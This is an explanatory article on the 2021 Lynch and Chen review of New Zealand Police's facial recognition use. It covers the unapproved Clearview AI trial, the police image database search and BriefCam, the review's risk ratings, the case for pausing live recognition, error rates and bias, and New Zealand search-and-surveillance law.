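# The 2021 Lynch and Chen review of facial recognition in New Zealand Police

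## The Clearview AI trial and how the review was made

In December 2021 New Zealand Police published an independent review of their use of facial recognition, software that turns a face in an image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Police had commissioned the review from Nessa Lynch, a legal scholar at Victoria University of Wellington, and Andrew Chen, a computer vision researcher at the University of Auckland. Lynch and Chen concluded in *Facial Recognition Technology* that, as of November 2021, Police use of the software was limited and relatively low-risk. They found no evidence that Police were using it on live camera feeds or formally planning to. They advised Police to keep any such use on hold and made nine other recommendations.

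The review followed a police unit's trial of Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces, in early 2020. The unit ran the trial without the Privacy Commissioner's knowledge or the Police Executive's approval.

### How facial recognition works

The software first detects a face in a photograph or video frame. It then normalises the face, scaling and rotating it so that it lines up with other faces. Next, an algorithm extracts the features that set this person apart, which together make up a template. A few of these features can be described in words, such as the distance between the eyes, but most are too complex. The system compares this template with one or more stored ones and scores how alike each pair is. If a score passes a threshold, the system reports a match.

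A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, meaning matches between images of two different people, but it misses more true matches, especially where bad light, a cap or an old photograph has lowered the score. The sensible setting depends on how the matches will be used. A detective with a week to check a list of candidates can tolerate false positives that would be serious for an officer about to stop someone in the street.

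One-to-one matching checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching searches a database of faces for the person in an image, so even a small error rate can produce several wrong matches in one search. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. A phone using it would hardly ever unlock for the wrong person. But the main Police image database held offender photographs of about 800,000 people, and searching all of them with the same system would bring up eight wrong people on average.

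In *On facial recognition, police, and regulation of new technologies* (May 2020), Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues explained a further difficulty. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the system should report no match, but it may offer a lookalike instead.

Facial recognition can also be retrospective or live. Retrospective systems search footage or images after the event. Live systems compare the faces in a running video feed with a watchlist, a set of face images of wanted people, and send an alert as soon as they find a match. Lynch and Chen still count a system as live if there is a delay of seconds or even minutes. The Clearview searches were one-to-many and retrospective, and they ran against a database that no police force had compiled.

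### The trial

Clearview had copied about 2.8 billion face images from social media and other public websites, usually against the sites' terms of service. A user uploads a picture and gets back matching images with links to the pages they came from. Police first contacted the company in January 2020. On 31 January a Clearview employee emailed them to recommend the tool for counter-terrorism, and the company supplied a report in which the tool had scored 100 percent on a test using members of the US Congress. Few groups have more photos on American websites, so Police could learn little from the result about how well the tool would identify a suspect in Auckland.

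The High Tech Crime Group, which regularly tries out new software for Police, took up the offer. In a reply to an official information request that June, New Zealand Police (2020) said the trial began on 19 February and the last search was on 19 March. The unit worked under the standard terms on Clearview's website and signed no specific contract.

RNZ, the national broadcaster, revealed all this on 13 May 2020 in *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020), after obtaining documents under the Official Information Act. In the week before, Police spokespeople had twice told RNZ that the trial was still running, but Police then withdrew those statements and said it was over. John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, had not heard of the trial until RNZ contacted him. Andrew Coster, the Police Commissioner, had not heard of it either, though he took office only after it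 ended. RNZ later reported that Cabinet had not approved the trial.

"Without clearance" is a little too strong. According to New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020), an internal stocktake finished that July, the unit had consulted Police's own legal and privacy staff, who advised that any investigative use would first need a formal legal review and a privacy impact assessment. An operational governance group had supported the test. The Privacy Commissioner told Gavaghan and colleagues that consulting his office on such a proposal was good practice but not formally required. However, the trial did not have approval from the Police Executive, and outside bodies that might have objected were not told about it.

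There are two accounts of the searches. Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations, told RNZ there were about 150 searches of police volunteers and roughly 30 of persons of interest (*Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech*, 2020). The searches for persons of interest covered about five suspects, each searched for several times, and produced one successful match, for someone whose photograph was already in the media. The stocktake lists 133 searches using volunteers' faces "and other available images", plus 49 that three users ran on real case data with no positive results. The totals are close, at about 180 and 182, but the split and the outcome differ. One possible explanation is that the "other available images" included wanted people whose pictures Police had already given to the media, in which case Fitzgerald's single match could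 be among the 133.

Emails Police released to RNZ show that the first images submitted were of wanted people who looked "to be of Māori or Polynesian ethnicity", and of "Irish roof contractors". Fitzgerald said the unit had chosen them partly to see whether Clearview, like some other systems, performed poorly on non-European faces. He said the test "confirmed it didn't work".

Police said they dropped the tool because of that poor performance. Chen, whom RNZ consulted as an outside expert a year before Police engaged him, was not surprised, because Clearview drew largely on American sources and a system cannot recognise New Zealanders who are not in its data. The legal review and privacy assessment would have come next if the tool had performed better, so Police never had to decide whether such a tool was acceptable in principle.

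In their review, Lynch and Chen call the episode a "short, non-operational test". The wording is almost exactly that of the stocktake, and it is accurate in that Police bought no licences and never deployed the software. But three users did search for people in real cases. In the June 2020 letter, Police wrote that the uploaded pictures showed unknown people associated with crimes, and that if Clearview had identified anyone, inquiries would have followed "to confirm or negate the identity via traditional means". Lynch and Chen's account of the test leaves out both the suspects and the number of searches, which is a real weakness in a report that exists because of the trial. They did, however, rate this use of the technology as high risk.

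### From stocktake to review

Coster ordered the stocktake within a week of the first story. "We missed that crucial consultation," he said of the failure to consult the Privacy Commissioner, as quoted in RNZ's *Police 'stocktake' surveillance tech after Clearview AI facial recognition trial* (2020). The stocktake lists close to 20 technologies that Police had tested, trialled or rolled out, and describes the overall Police approach as "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through". It recommends central governance of new technology, a written policy on it, and a closer study of the ethical and privacy implications of tools already in use.

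A privacy adviser in Police's Assurance Group wrote the stocktake, and that group's privacy team was among those the High Tech Crime Group had consulted about Clearview. The Independent Police Conduct Authority, the statutory body that handles complaints against Police, provided some outside scrutiny by overseeing the exercise after it received several complaints about the trial. Its November 2020 summary, *Use of emergent technologies*, added the Government Chief Data Steward to the list of those Police had failed to consult, and agreed with the outcome and recommendations. By then Police had set up the new governance group and, in September, issued a policy on trials.

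In December 2020, Chen and Allen objected in *The trialling of new tech by NZ Police leaves more questions* that outsiders could not see which trials the governance groups were considering or what criteria they used. Chen and Allen suggested setting up an ethics group with external members, and that Police pledge not to use facial recognition on live CCTV feeds and revisit the pledge every five years.

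Police had already promised an outside panel in September, and they announced its six members in March 2021 in *Next steps in Police's commitment to the safe and responsible use* (New Zealand Police, 2021). Colin Gavaghan, a professor of law and emerging technologies, became the first chair. The panel gives ethical and policy advice on proposals that Police choose to refer to it.

Police commissioned the review on 14 April. They gave the two researchers six months and said they expected to publish the paper after an internal review (New Zealand Police, *Police engages experts to better understand facial recognition technology*, 2021). Lynch worked mainly on criminal and youth justice, but also studied DNA, facial recognition and state surveillance. Chen had written his doctorate in computer systems engineering on tracking people across cameras while protecting their privacy.

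Under the terms of reference, Lynch and Chen were to define facial recognition and sort its policing uses along a spectrum. They were also to establish what Police were doing, what Police planned to do, and what Police could do with capability they already owned. Lynch and Chen were to gather evidence on benefits and on rights, including evidence relating to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the Crown and Māori, whose principles bear on government decisions. They were then to advise which uses were safe and appropriate and what safeguards those uses needed.

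They read the legal and technical literature, privacy assessments, earlier official information releases and two draft Police frameworks for new technology. Their main source on actual practice was interviews. Police gave them what they call "unfettered access" to relevant staff, documents and units, and they spoke to twelve business areas:

- Criminal Investigations, the High Tech Crime Group, Forensics (biometrics) and the National Biometric Information Office, which manages the image database
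- Auckland District and Wellington District Intelligence
- Legal Services and the Privacy Team
- Mobility and Digital, and the Chief Information Officer
- the staff responsible for number-plate recognition and for Auror, a private crime-reporting and camera platform
- the office of the deputy chief executive for Insights and Deployment

Lynch and Chen met separately with Auror and with SaferCities, two companies through which Police access other people's cameras. They asked every interviewee the same core questions, which covered what the person understood by facial recognition, which products their unit used and from which vendors, how it had acquired them, and what legal, ethical and community checks had taken place. They also asked who could see the results, whether any decision followed automatically, how accurate a system had to be before staff would trust it, and which risks worried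 the interviewee.

Lynch and Chen did not fully review how Police collect and keep face images, partly because the Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner were already investigating police photography of members of the public, including Māori youths in Wairarapa who were not suspected of any offence. They also did not evaluate camera networks owned by councils and businesses, or the wider role in policing of open-source images (pictures gathered from public websites and social media).

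### How independent was it?

Within two days of the announcement, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told RNZ (*State surveillance body cautions over police facial recognition technology*, 2021) that police forces often bring in experts to justify technology they have already adopted. Lynch replied that she and Chen were well-known independent researchers and that, although confidential information would constrain them, they would tell the public about anything worrying they found.

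Some features of the arrangement support Guariglia's view. Police paid for the work and set its terms, and one of the tasks was "discussing and dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance", a wording that implies the fears were myths. Lynch and Chen had to discuss it with Police before speaking to indigenous experts about Te Tiriti. All interviewees received the draft to check what it said about their own area, and could comment further at an internal briefing. Lynch and Chen's access was also incomplete. They resorted to Official Information Act requests to learn more about the identity checks that Police staff ran against immigration records, more than 250,000 in a year, and Police did not respond in time for publication.

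The method is a bigger limitation than the fact-checking, which is normal practice and was disclosed by Lynch and Chen. Chen later called the work an "audit" in the University of Auckland's *Andrew Chen* (2022) and said Police "weren't sure at the time" how they were using the software. But the methods section describes interviews and documents, with no inspection of search logs or devices. This supports the finding that two informed researchers asked widely and heard of no live use, but they could have missed an unofficial trial by a few officers, which is roughly what the Clearview affair had been.

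Police had not, however, picked friendly authors. In December 2020 Lynch had co-written a study which concluded, in RNZ's summary, that the technology for mass surveillance was already in place in New Zealand and the rules were far too loose. Chen proposed a pledge on live CCTV the same month, so the review's best-known recommendation was close to a view he had published before Police engaged him. That makes it hard to argue that Police bought the conclusion, but it also means he did not come to the question fresh. The two declared seats on government data and biometrics bodies, Lynch's role as chair of an advisory group for an airport queue-counting trial, and Chen's membership of the Privacy Foundation, but no Police posts.

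Both Chen and Lynch went to work for Police after the review. In November 2022 Chen was still a research fellow at Auckland and also worked for a venture capital firm, though by then he had joined Police's expert panel. He therefore joined the Police staff at least eleven months after the review appeared. By July 2024 he was chief advisor for technology assurance, in a unit that Police had formed after the Clearview trial, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use*. He still held the post in March 2025, when he described it in *Acceptable Use of Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) as managing technology-related risks for staff, Police and the public. Police named Lynch as Academic Director of their training college in a June 2023 news item (New Zealand Police, 2023). She has since left for University College Cork and sits on the expert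 panel, as New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies* shows.

Nothing suggests that either of them had such a job in mind in 2021, and hiring a critic to run the checks he had called for is a reasonable way to act on his advice. The pool of experts was also tiny. Gavaghan, whose panel commented on the draft review, had written about the Clearview trial with Chen in 2020, and both Gavaghan and Lynch had given feedback on Chen and Allen's article. Their later jobs matter most for judging what Police did next. When Chen explained the Police policy on facial recognition to the public in a July 2024 webinar, he was speaking as one of the officials responsible for it.

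## What Police were using and how the review ranked the risks

In November 2021, some Police staff unlocked their work phones with facial recognition, and a specialist unit could use it to search recorded footage for a face. Police were also about to add it to the Image Management System (IMS), their database of formally collected face images.

Lynch and Chen give a lot of weight to the fact that officers already did most of this work by eye. A detective with enough time can find a known suspect in a week of CCTV footage, and can check the result by watching the clip when software does the search instead. But no police force could watch every camera in a city and record where each person went, so software that did this would give Police information they could never have had before. Lynch and Chen call this a new capability and warn Police that it raises different questions from software that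 speeds up existing work.

### Phones and the argument against a total ban

Police issued staff with iPhones, which they could choose to unlock with Face ID. Police do not hold the reference images, and the check affects nobody outside the organisation. Interviewees also mentioned staff entry to buildings and visitor sign-in as possible uses of facial recognition. For visitors, Lynch and Chen wanted signs, another way to get in, and openness about how Police would store and delete the images.

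Lynch and Chen use the phones to argue against a blanket ban on police facial recognition, which would probably prohibit harmless uses like this one. That is a fair objection to a loosely worded ban, but a ban could exempt one-to-one matching. Griffeye, a tool investigators use to sort child abuse material, supports their argument better. It compares faces across large collections of images to help find victims, so even a ban limited to one-to-many matching might prohibit its use.

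### The Image Management System

The National Biometric Information Office, a police office that also keeps fingerprint records, runs the IMS. The ABIS 2 project was meant to add a face-matching algorithm to the IMS, made by the Japanese firm NEC and supplied through an American company, DataWorks Plus. The database held 1.85 million photographs of about 800,000 offenders, about 245,000 firearms licence photographs and 1,500 records from the child sex offender register. Police had planned to switch on the new search by September 2020 but were still working on procedures and technical problems when the review appeared.

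Few people outside Police knew about the project. RNZ (2020) reported that the police minister received no briefings on facial recognition in the previous parliamentary term until the Clearview story broke, even though the ABIS 2 rollout cost $23 million.

New Zealand Police's *IMS Photo Manager and ABIS 2 Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020) describes how a search would work. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect sends a written request, which a supervisor must approve. Staff at the biometric office run the search, and the system lists the images that pass the match threshold, highest score first. The staff then examine the candidates and decide whether to release any to the investigator. The design had no connection to live CCTV.

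Lynch and Chen also describe several limits they learned about in interviews. The office would cap the number of results, perhaps at the top twenty, with some flexibility for serious crimes. The cap would discourage speculative searches and keep more uninvolved people out of the results. There were only five examiners, and each had to complete a three-year training course. Investigators were to treat a match as a lead and confirm it with other information, such as fingerprints or DNA. The wait for an answer would also discourage officers from running searches just to see what came up.

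Lynch and Chen rated the system as low risk with these safeguards, but the privacy assessment rated the risks as high without controls and medium with them, although its scale also counted damage to Police's reputation. Lynch and Chen's low rating applied to the system as designed, since Police had not finished writing the rules it depended on.

Lynch and Chen understood that, under one of those rules, the office would search firearms licence photographs only if the incident involved a firearm. The 2020 assessment has no such condition. It says staff would compare suspect images with all the sets of photographs of known people, including missing persons, whose photographs Police receive to help find them, and firearms licence holders. Police may have added the condition later, but a police manager did not mention it when he described the system to Carla Amos of the New Zealand Police Association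 in 2025. He listed firearms licence photographs among the images the system searches, and said it does not search passport or driver licence photographs.

Lynch and Chen describe this kind of matching as a faster version of searching the database by hand. But the same manager told Amos that before the software arrived, officers posted the unknown face on an internal noticeboard or added it to a "Famous Faces" slide, and waited for a colleague to recognise it. Nobody was comparing a CCTV still with photographs of 800,000 people. Lynch and Chen define a new capability by what was impractical for humans before, so there is a good case that the IMS search is one.

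### Why separate image stores matter

Police hold many other pictures of faces. Officers file photographs from the field in the National Intelligence Application, the main police intelligence database. Video interviews with victims of family violence sit in a separate evidence store. Officers also have photographs on their work phones, where Police cannot see them centrally. Lynch and Chen found that these collections were kept separately, with little or no means of searching them together.

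This separation limits who can turn up in a search. An officer may photograph a teenager in the street who is not suspected of anything and file the picture in the intelligence database. An IMS search does not include that picture, so the teenager will not appear as a candidate when a detective looks for a burglar. If Police joined the two systems, the teenager could appear in any later search. The pool of searchable images would also be larger and contain more badly lit roadside pictures, which would make errors more likely.

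The plan to make firearms licence photographs searchable shows how photograph databases can be merged one at a time. Lynch and three other researchers had criticised the plan in a 2020 study because Police had collected the photographs to run a licensing scheme. Lynch and Chen point out that adding driver licence photographs would be only one step further, and would take in the vast majority of the population. Police could already look at driver licence images to check a named person's identity, which is very different from searching everyone's photographs to identify a stranger.

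### Recorded footage and BriefCam

The High Tech Crime Group, which had tried out Clearview, also ran BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video. Investigators give the unit footage that Police have obtained lawfully from fixed cameras. The unit can search it for a red cap, a number plate or a particular face, and the program returns the relevant clips for a person to review. Police use BriefCam to look for a known face in footage, and the IMS to try to identify an unknown one.

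Police also had Nuix, which searches seized data for faces, weapons and tattoos, and Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones and can search their pictures for faces. Lynch and Chen were not sure whether Police had used Cellebrite's facial recognition. Interviewees said investigators generally used face matching only as a last resort, though its use might grow as it proved useful.

Lynch and Chen rate this kind of search as medium-low risk in their chapter on uses and medium in two later chapters. Their main concern is that the software may miss the suspect or pick out the wrong person, so they suggest having more than one person review the results. They also think it could protect privacy, because officers would watch less footage of people who have nothing to do with the case. The software still has to analyse those people's faces to find the suspect's.

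The review's findings on BriefCam contradict a report that Police had received five months earlier. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, had carried out what New Zealand Police (2021) described as a stocktake of algorithms in use or development. Its June 2021 report said that Police were not using facial recognition in BriefCam. Lynch and Chen found that Police could use the program to find faces in recorded footage and had done so to a limited extent. They suggest that Police might have bought the feature between the two reports, or that Taylor Fry meant only live feeds, which BriefCam can also handle.

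The second explanation is more plausible. In November 2020, a story by RNZ (2020) about Police's own July stocktake had already described BriefCam as a tool that "spots faces". This does not settle the matter, because spotting a face is not the same as matching it. But two sets of experts with inside access disagreed within six months about what one police unit's software was doing.

### Open-source images and other people's cameras

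In November 2021 Police had no facial recognition system running on open-source images, although interviewees said there could be interest in one later. For example, if Police have a photograph of a known drug dealer talking to two people they can't identify, a tool like Clearview could suggest names for the two from open-source images, or show places where they often go.

Lynch and Chen rate this use as high risk and "very problematic", and advise Police to avoid it. People post pictures for their friends or employers and have not agreed to join a police line-up. The pool could include almost anyone, whatever their history with Police. The pictures may also be fake, for example with an innocent person's face put into an incriminating scene. The advice could be hard to enforce, because individual officers did some informal searching outside the official team.

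Police said they owned no cameras in public spaces, but they could watch many live feeds through the third-party systems of Auror, SaferCities and Auckland Transport, whose cameras they could also turn remotely. Lynch and Chen satisfied themselves that Police could not run facial recognition over these connections. But the shops and councils that own the cameras might have it on their own systems. A shop could tell Police that its system had matched a wanted man, or offer to add police photographs to its watchlist.

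Interviewees disagreed about whether to accept such offers. Lynch and Chen acknowledge that the arrangement resembles asking a shopkeeper to look out for someone, but they consider it a new capability because the software scans continuously. They also reason that a person stopped because of a match is in the same position whoever owns the software. Police should therefore, in their view, apply their own rules to third-party systems and refuse live matches from shops for as long as Police themselves rule out live matching.

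### Counting people and reading emotions

Police had tried, but no longer used, a system that counted people queuing at stations and recorded how long they waited, to help plan staffing. Other possible uses of such software were estimating the size of a crowd, sorting the people in it by age or sex, and trying to judge its mood so that commanders could calm a protest before it turned violent. Lynch and Chen cite a test in which emotion recognition software from Microsoft and Google had a true positive accuracy of only 60 percent. They consider the technology too unreliable for real-world use and say the public had not yet accepted applications of this sort.

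### The four risk levels

Lynch and Chen sort facial recognition into four levels of risk, each with a list of attributes. They call the scheme a starting point and say that a low rating does not justify lighter oversight. The main attributes are as follows.

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Lower | Opt-in consent with a real alternative; little at stake for the individual; one-to-one matching of lawfully obtained images; anonymous counting with footage deleted at once |
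| Medium | Retrospective analysis of lawfully obtained data, with trained people making the final decision; one agency searching another's images; one-to-many "identity verification"; private suppliers; anonymous statistics on age, sex and the like; "isolated" live use at a particular place and time |
| High | Grave consequences for the individual; one-to-many identification of an unknown person; decisions in real time; footage from public spaces; open-source images; privately controlled systems without police checks; low or uncertain accuracy; several technologies combined; possible effects on Māori; reading the mood of a crowd |
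| Unacceptable for now | Tracking individuals, building detailed profiles of them or recognising them from a distance; highly automated systems used without consent; use by officers without controls or audit trails; profiling individuals by mood |

Suppose a street camera records a man assaulting someone outside a bar, and a week later a detective asks the biometric office to compare a still with the offender photographs in the IMS. In their chapter on uses, Lynch and Chen rate this as low risk. Under the four-level scheme, it seems to be medium risk, because it is a retrospective search of lawfully obtained images and a trained examiner checks the result. But it also has at least three high-risk attributes: the man is unknown, the footage comes from a public place, and the system's accuracy is uncertain for part of the population, because Lynch and Chen found no studies of how well any system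 recognises Māori or Pasifika faces.

Lynch and Chen rate one-to-many "identity verification" as medium risk and one-to-many "identification" as high, but elsewhere they define verification as a one-to-one check, so the first category contradicts their own definition. They may have meant cases where a man in custody gives a name and Police search the whole database to see whether his face appears under a different one. On that reading, his case is medium risk and the stranger outside the bar is high risk. The main purpose of the IMS search would then also be high risk, even though Lynch and Chen rate that search as low risk where they list it by name.

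Suppose the detective also wants to search licence photographs. If the attacker had no gun, the rule described to Lynch and Chen would keep firearms licences out of the search. Without that rule, the search would cover about 245,000 more people. If the system wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100,000, it would flag two or three more innocent people on average. Adding driver licences would expose most adults to the risk of a false match. Lynch and Chen say that risk may rise as Police add images collected for other purposes, and they list this as a particular concern in both entries on one-to-many matching. But they don't say in either entry how much wider a search must become before its risk rating rises, so the detective's search could grow to cover most of the country and keep the same rating.

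Finally, suppose the office runs the search within minutes, while the man is still nearby. Lynch and Chen would now treat the search as live, because officers could act at once to catch him, and they list real-time decisions as high risk. But if Police had set up a camera outside that bar for one evening and deleted the data straight afterwards, this might count as "isolated" live use, which is medium risk. In their chapter on uses, Lynch and Chen call live facial recognition the most high-risk usage of all and make no exception for such a setup. The medium rating may be meant for narrow cases, such as a camera used to look for someone who has threatened people in a particular building. But officers there would also have to decide in real time how to respond to an alert, which is a high-risk attribute. The advice to pause live use has no exception for isolated cases either, so the medium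 rating made no practical difference while Police followed that advice.

BriefCam is even harder to assign to one risk level. Lynch and Chen rate searches of this kind as medium or medium-low risk, but they list tracking individuals as unacceptable, and a program that follows one person through hours of street footage could be used for that.

Officials applying the scheme have to decide whether one high-risk attribute makes the whole use high risk. If it does, nearly every police search qualifies, because Māori are over-represented in police data and possible effects on Māori are on the high-risk list. Otherwise, officials must weigh the attributes without guidance on how much each one counts. They must also decide how far safeguards can lower a rating and how long a delay makes a search retrospective. The lists help identify what makes a proposal more dangerous, but two careful officials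 could easily give the same proposal different ratings.

### The tools in use by 2026

Police began using the IMS face search in March 2022. RNZ's *NZ Police used facial recognition technology 89 times since 2022* (2024) reports that they had run 89 searches by early September 2024, none of them live. The 2020 privacy assessment had expected at least 15,000 records a year from facial searches and match reports. The figures may not count the same things, because the software also runs automatic checks. New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024) explains that the system compares a person's first arrest photograph, and the photograph in a new firearms licence record, with existing police images to detect false or duplicate identities. A licence applicant's face can therefore go through a one-to-many search even when there is no crime to investigate, although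 a person checks any possible match.

In June 2025 a dedicated team of four took over searches for investigators, and Amos reported 98 searches by 19 September. If that total covers only the new team, the team ran more searches in under four months than Police had in the previous two and a half years. One examiner compares the faces and writes a report, a second reviews it, and a supervisor approves it before it goes to the investigator, usually within a day or two.

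The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *New Zealand* (2026) lists ABIS 2, BriefCam, Griffeye and Cellebrite among the tools Police were using as of June 2026. It includes facial recognition among Police's uses of BriefCam, and repeats a police claim that the program cuts the time needed to analyse three months of footage from six weeks to two hours. Police have given conflicting answers about whether BriefCam and Cellebrite provide facial recognition. In a July 2022 letter, New Zealand Police (2022) named both among the tools containing "our facial recognition capability", and said they used the tools only on material already recorded. In 2024 they told RNZ that neither program was set up for facial recognition.

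Police have been consistent about live use, and in January 2026 they wrote that they do not use facial recognition on camera feeds (New Zealand Police, 2026). However, the 2024 policy allows for covert uses that Police cannot disclose without harming investigations, so the public list of tools may be incomplete.

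## Why the review advised a pause on live facial recognition

Lynch and Chen found that Police were neither using live facial recognition nor formally planning to in November 2021. Their first recommendation was still that Police stop considering it for a minimum period and say so publicly. The police staff they interviewed broadly agreed that the technology was not ready for New Zealand, so the pause changed little in practice. Lynch and Chen hoped the announcement would reassure people that police surveillance had limits.

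### What Police might use it for

Interviewees saw some worthwhile uses for live facial recognition. A camera could watch for someone who had threatened people at a particular building, so that no officer had to stand guard all day. Police could look for an armed suspect or a terrorism suspect on the run. At large events, a camera van could identify dangerous people or those with outstanding arrest warrants. Interviewees also mentioned using the technology for prolific offenders and high-volume property crime.

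Several of them cited the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks as a reason to use facial recognition. But a watchlist contains only people police already know to look for, and the Christchurch gunman was not on one. Live matching would be more useful for finding a known attacker who had escaped.

Lynch and Chen wanted any future use limited to the most serious situations, but they doubted that a list of serious offences would achieve this. Someone planning a terrorist attack may so far have committed only a lesser offence under the Arms Act. If Police lowered the threshold to include that person, they would also include many people who posed little danger. A list of offences also wouldn't cover a missing child, who has committed no offence.

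The problem can be solved. New Zealand's Search and Surveillance Act allows the most intrusive kinds of surveillance for offences punishable by seven years or more in prison, and for various Arms Act offences. A draft European Union law that Lynch and Chen describe instead limited live facial recognition partly by its purpose. It allowed live use for threats to life, terrorism, serious crime and searches for victims, normally with approval from a judge or independent authority for each use.

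### The argument for a pause

Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera, though Police have reason to look for almost none of them. Searching recorded footage of a burglary is more targeted because it covers people who were near a known crime. Lynch and Chen warn that live recognition could discourage people from joining a protest. Police interviewees often raised privacy but hardly mentioned other rights.

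Lynch and Chen have good grounds for calling live matching a new capability, because it makes thousands of comparisons at once, which officers do not already do. Supporters argue in a New Zealand Police Association article that it only automates what officers do when they compare CCTV images with lawfully held photographs, but that is true only of each single comparison.

Live alerts also force quick decisions. Lynch and Chen describe how police in Michigan arrested a man and held him overnight because of a faulty match. That match came from recorded footage, so investigators had time to check it. An officer in the street has much less time and is probably a poor judge of the match. In research that Lynch and Chen cite, ordinary people were much worse than the software at comparing faces, and even trained examiners only equalled it.

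Lynch and Chen also found little evidence that live use worked. Few peer-reviewed studies had tested whether facial recognition helped police achieve their aims. Success stories were mostly anecdotes, and it was often unclear whether other leads had solved the case. Evaluations of British trials had reported inaccuracy and false positives. Even an accurate system might achieve less than the same officers would with ordinary methods, so they wanted Police to start with a clear problem and compare the alternatives.

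The last reason for advising a pause was public trust, which is central to "policing by consent", the idea that police depend on public approval and cooperation more than on force. Interviewees feared that a backlash against live facial recognition could spread to ordinary CCTV. Some also thought Police could lose public confidence by failing to use safe technology.

Lynch and Chen say flatly that live use is contrary to policing by consent, which goes further than their evidence. Most people in the American, British and Australian surveys they cite were comfortable with police or government using facial recognition for law enforcement, though most also wanted rules. New Zealand had no comparable survey, but 41 percent of people in a 2020 privacy survey there were concerned about CCTV and facial recognition. The evidence supports asking the public before live use begins, but it does not show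 that the public would refuse consent.

### Accuracy and false alerts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera scans 50,000 people at a festival and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Police get 18 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so nearly three in four alerts point to the wrong person. If the false positive rate falls to 0.01 percent, there are only about five false alerts. But if only two people on the watchlist attend, false alerts still outnumber true ones.

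A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a watchlist of 100 people gives a false alert for about 0.1 percent of passers-by, and a watchlist of 4,000 gives one for about 4 percent. Police could compensate with a higher match threshold, but the software would then miss more wanted people. Street cameras make that trade-off worse, because they often film people from above.

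Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lynch and Chen summarise tests of 189 commercial algorithms, published in December 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which many algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, algorithms developed in the United States tended to have high false positive rates for East Asian and for East and West African faces, but several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces. In one-to-many searches, false positive rates were high for African American women. Some algorithms did much better than others, so a police force needs test results for the one it intends to use.

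Lynch and Chen add that "more recent" NIST studies suggest ethnic and gender bias is disappearing, although some researchers doubt it. But the news article they cite is from January 2019, eleven months before NIST published its report on those 189 algorithms, so it cannot show that the differences in that report have since shrunk.

There was no study of Māori or Pasifika faces. The nearest local evidence was a 2019 test for a government identity service, which reported more missed matches for people with medium skin tones. Lynch and Chen reasonably infer that Māori and Pasifika people might face more errors. But a missed match is a different error from a false positive, which would lead an officer to stop the wrong person.

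Tā moko, traditional Māori tattooing, may also affect the accuracy of facial recognition. Lynch and Chen cite a 2010 study which found that facial tattoos disrupt face recognition, but it tested human viewers, not software. They also heard that sisters might share the same moko kauae, a woman's chin tattoo, and that a system could confuse them. The passport office had reported few problems with moko, but passport photographs are posed and well lit.

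### Māori and children

The concern about Māori would remain even if the technology became more accurate. According to 2019 government figures, Māori were about 16 percent of the population but 38 percent of people Police took action against, 42 percent of those convicted and 51 percent of prisoners. Lynch and Chen attribute this to several causes, including the effects of colonisation and bias in decision-making. They found no ethnic breakdown of the police image database, but expected Māori to be over-represented there too.

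If the festival watchlist had the same ethnic mix as the prison population, about nine of the 18 true alerts would be for Māori, even with software that recognised every group equally well. Police would already have grounds to look for someone with an arrest warrant, but not for people the system flags by mistake. False matches are more likely between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Māori faces could also produce more false alerts for Māori passers-by. If Police placed the cameras mostly in Māori neighbourhoods, most of the false alerts would be for people there, however good the software was.

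Children are about a fifth of the population and spend a lot of time in public places, so a street camera would inevitably scan them too. Lynch and Chen cite studies suggesting that facial recognition is less accurate for children, whose faces also change as they grow. New Zealand's youth justice law tries to let young offenders who meet their obligations avoid a permanent record, and keeping their photographs for matching could undermine that. Lynch and Chen also mention the School Strike for Climate as the sort of protest that live cameras might discourage young people from joining. They wanted Police to consult the Children's Commissioner before using the technology where children were likely to be.

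### Would a face-matching camera carry out a search?

Section 21 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. If using a live camera in a street counts as a "search", Police have to show that the search is reasonable, and they may need a warrant. By 2021, no New Zealand court had decided whether such use is a search, so Lynch and Chen worked from cases about ordinary cameras.

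The traditional rule was that police officers may do anything a private citizen may do unless the law forbids it. In *Hamed v R* (2011), a majority of the Supreme Court kept that rule. Chief Justice Elias disagreed and would have required officials to have positive legal authority for what they do. Lynch and Chen prefer her view but acknowledge that the majority rejected it. In the same case, Justice Blanchard thought that filming a public place was not normally a search but might be one if the equipment captured things the naked eye could not see.

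The Court of Appeal took up that idea in *Lorigan v R* (2012). Police had used an ordinary camera and a night-vision camera to secretly film an area visible from the street. The court decided that only the night-vision filming was a search. It still found the filming lawful, because no law forbade it and a citizen could have done the same.

Lynch and Chen suggest that a face-matching camera could also be carrying out a search, since it can do more than regular CCTV. The comparison with night vision is imperfect because a night-vision camera records things nobody could see in the dark, whereas face matching identifies a person whose face everyone in the street can already see. A court would have to decide whether people can reasonably expect strangers not to know who they are. Lynch and Chen advised Police to get a legal opinion before any decision on live use.

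Courts have since ruled mostly on software that reads number plates, usually in favour of Police. The District Court of New Zealand (2023) summarised a September 2021 decision on software that checked plates and alerted an officer in his car. The judge found that the software did routine police work more efficiently, that it was not a tracking device, and that the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public road. The software worked much like live facial recognition, because it alerted the officer as soon as it found a match.

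Other defendants challenged the way Police get plate data from Auror. RNZ (2024) reported that a court in Christchurch ruled that May that this was not a search. The Court of Appeal had sent one of the challenges back to the district court for more evidence about the system and how Police used it. That evidence was hard to get. A later RNZ story (2024) reported that Auror had no figure for the number of cameras and refused to list its customers and their locations.

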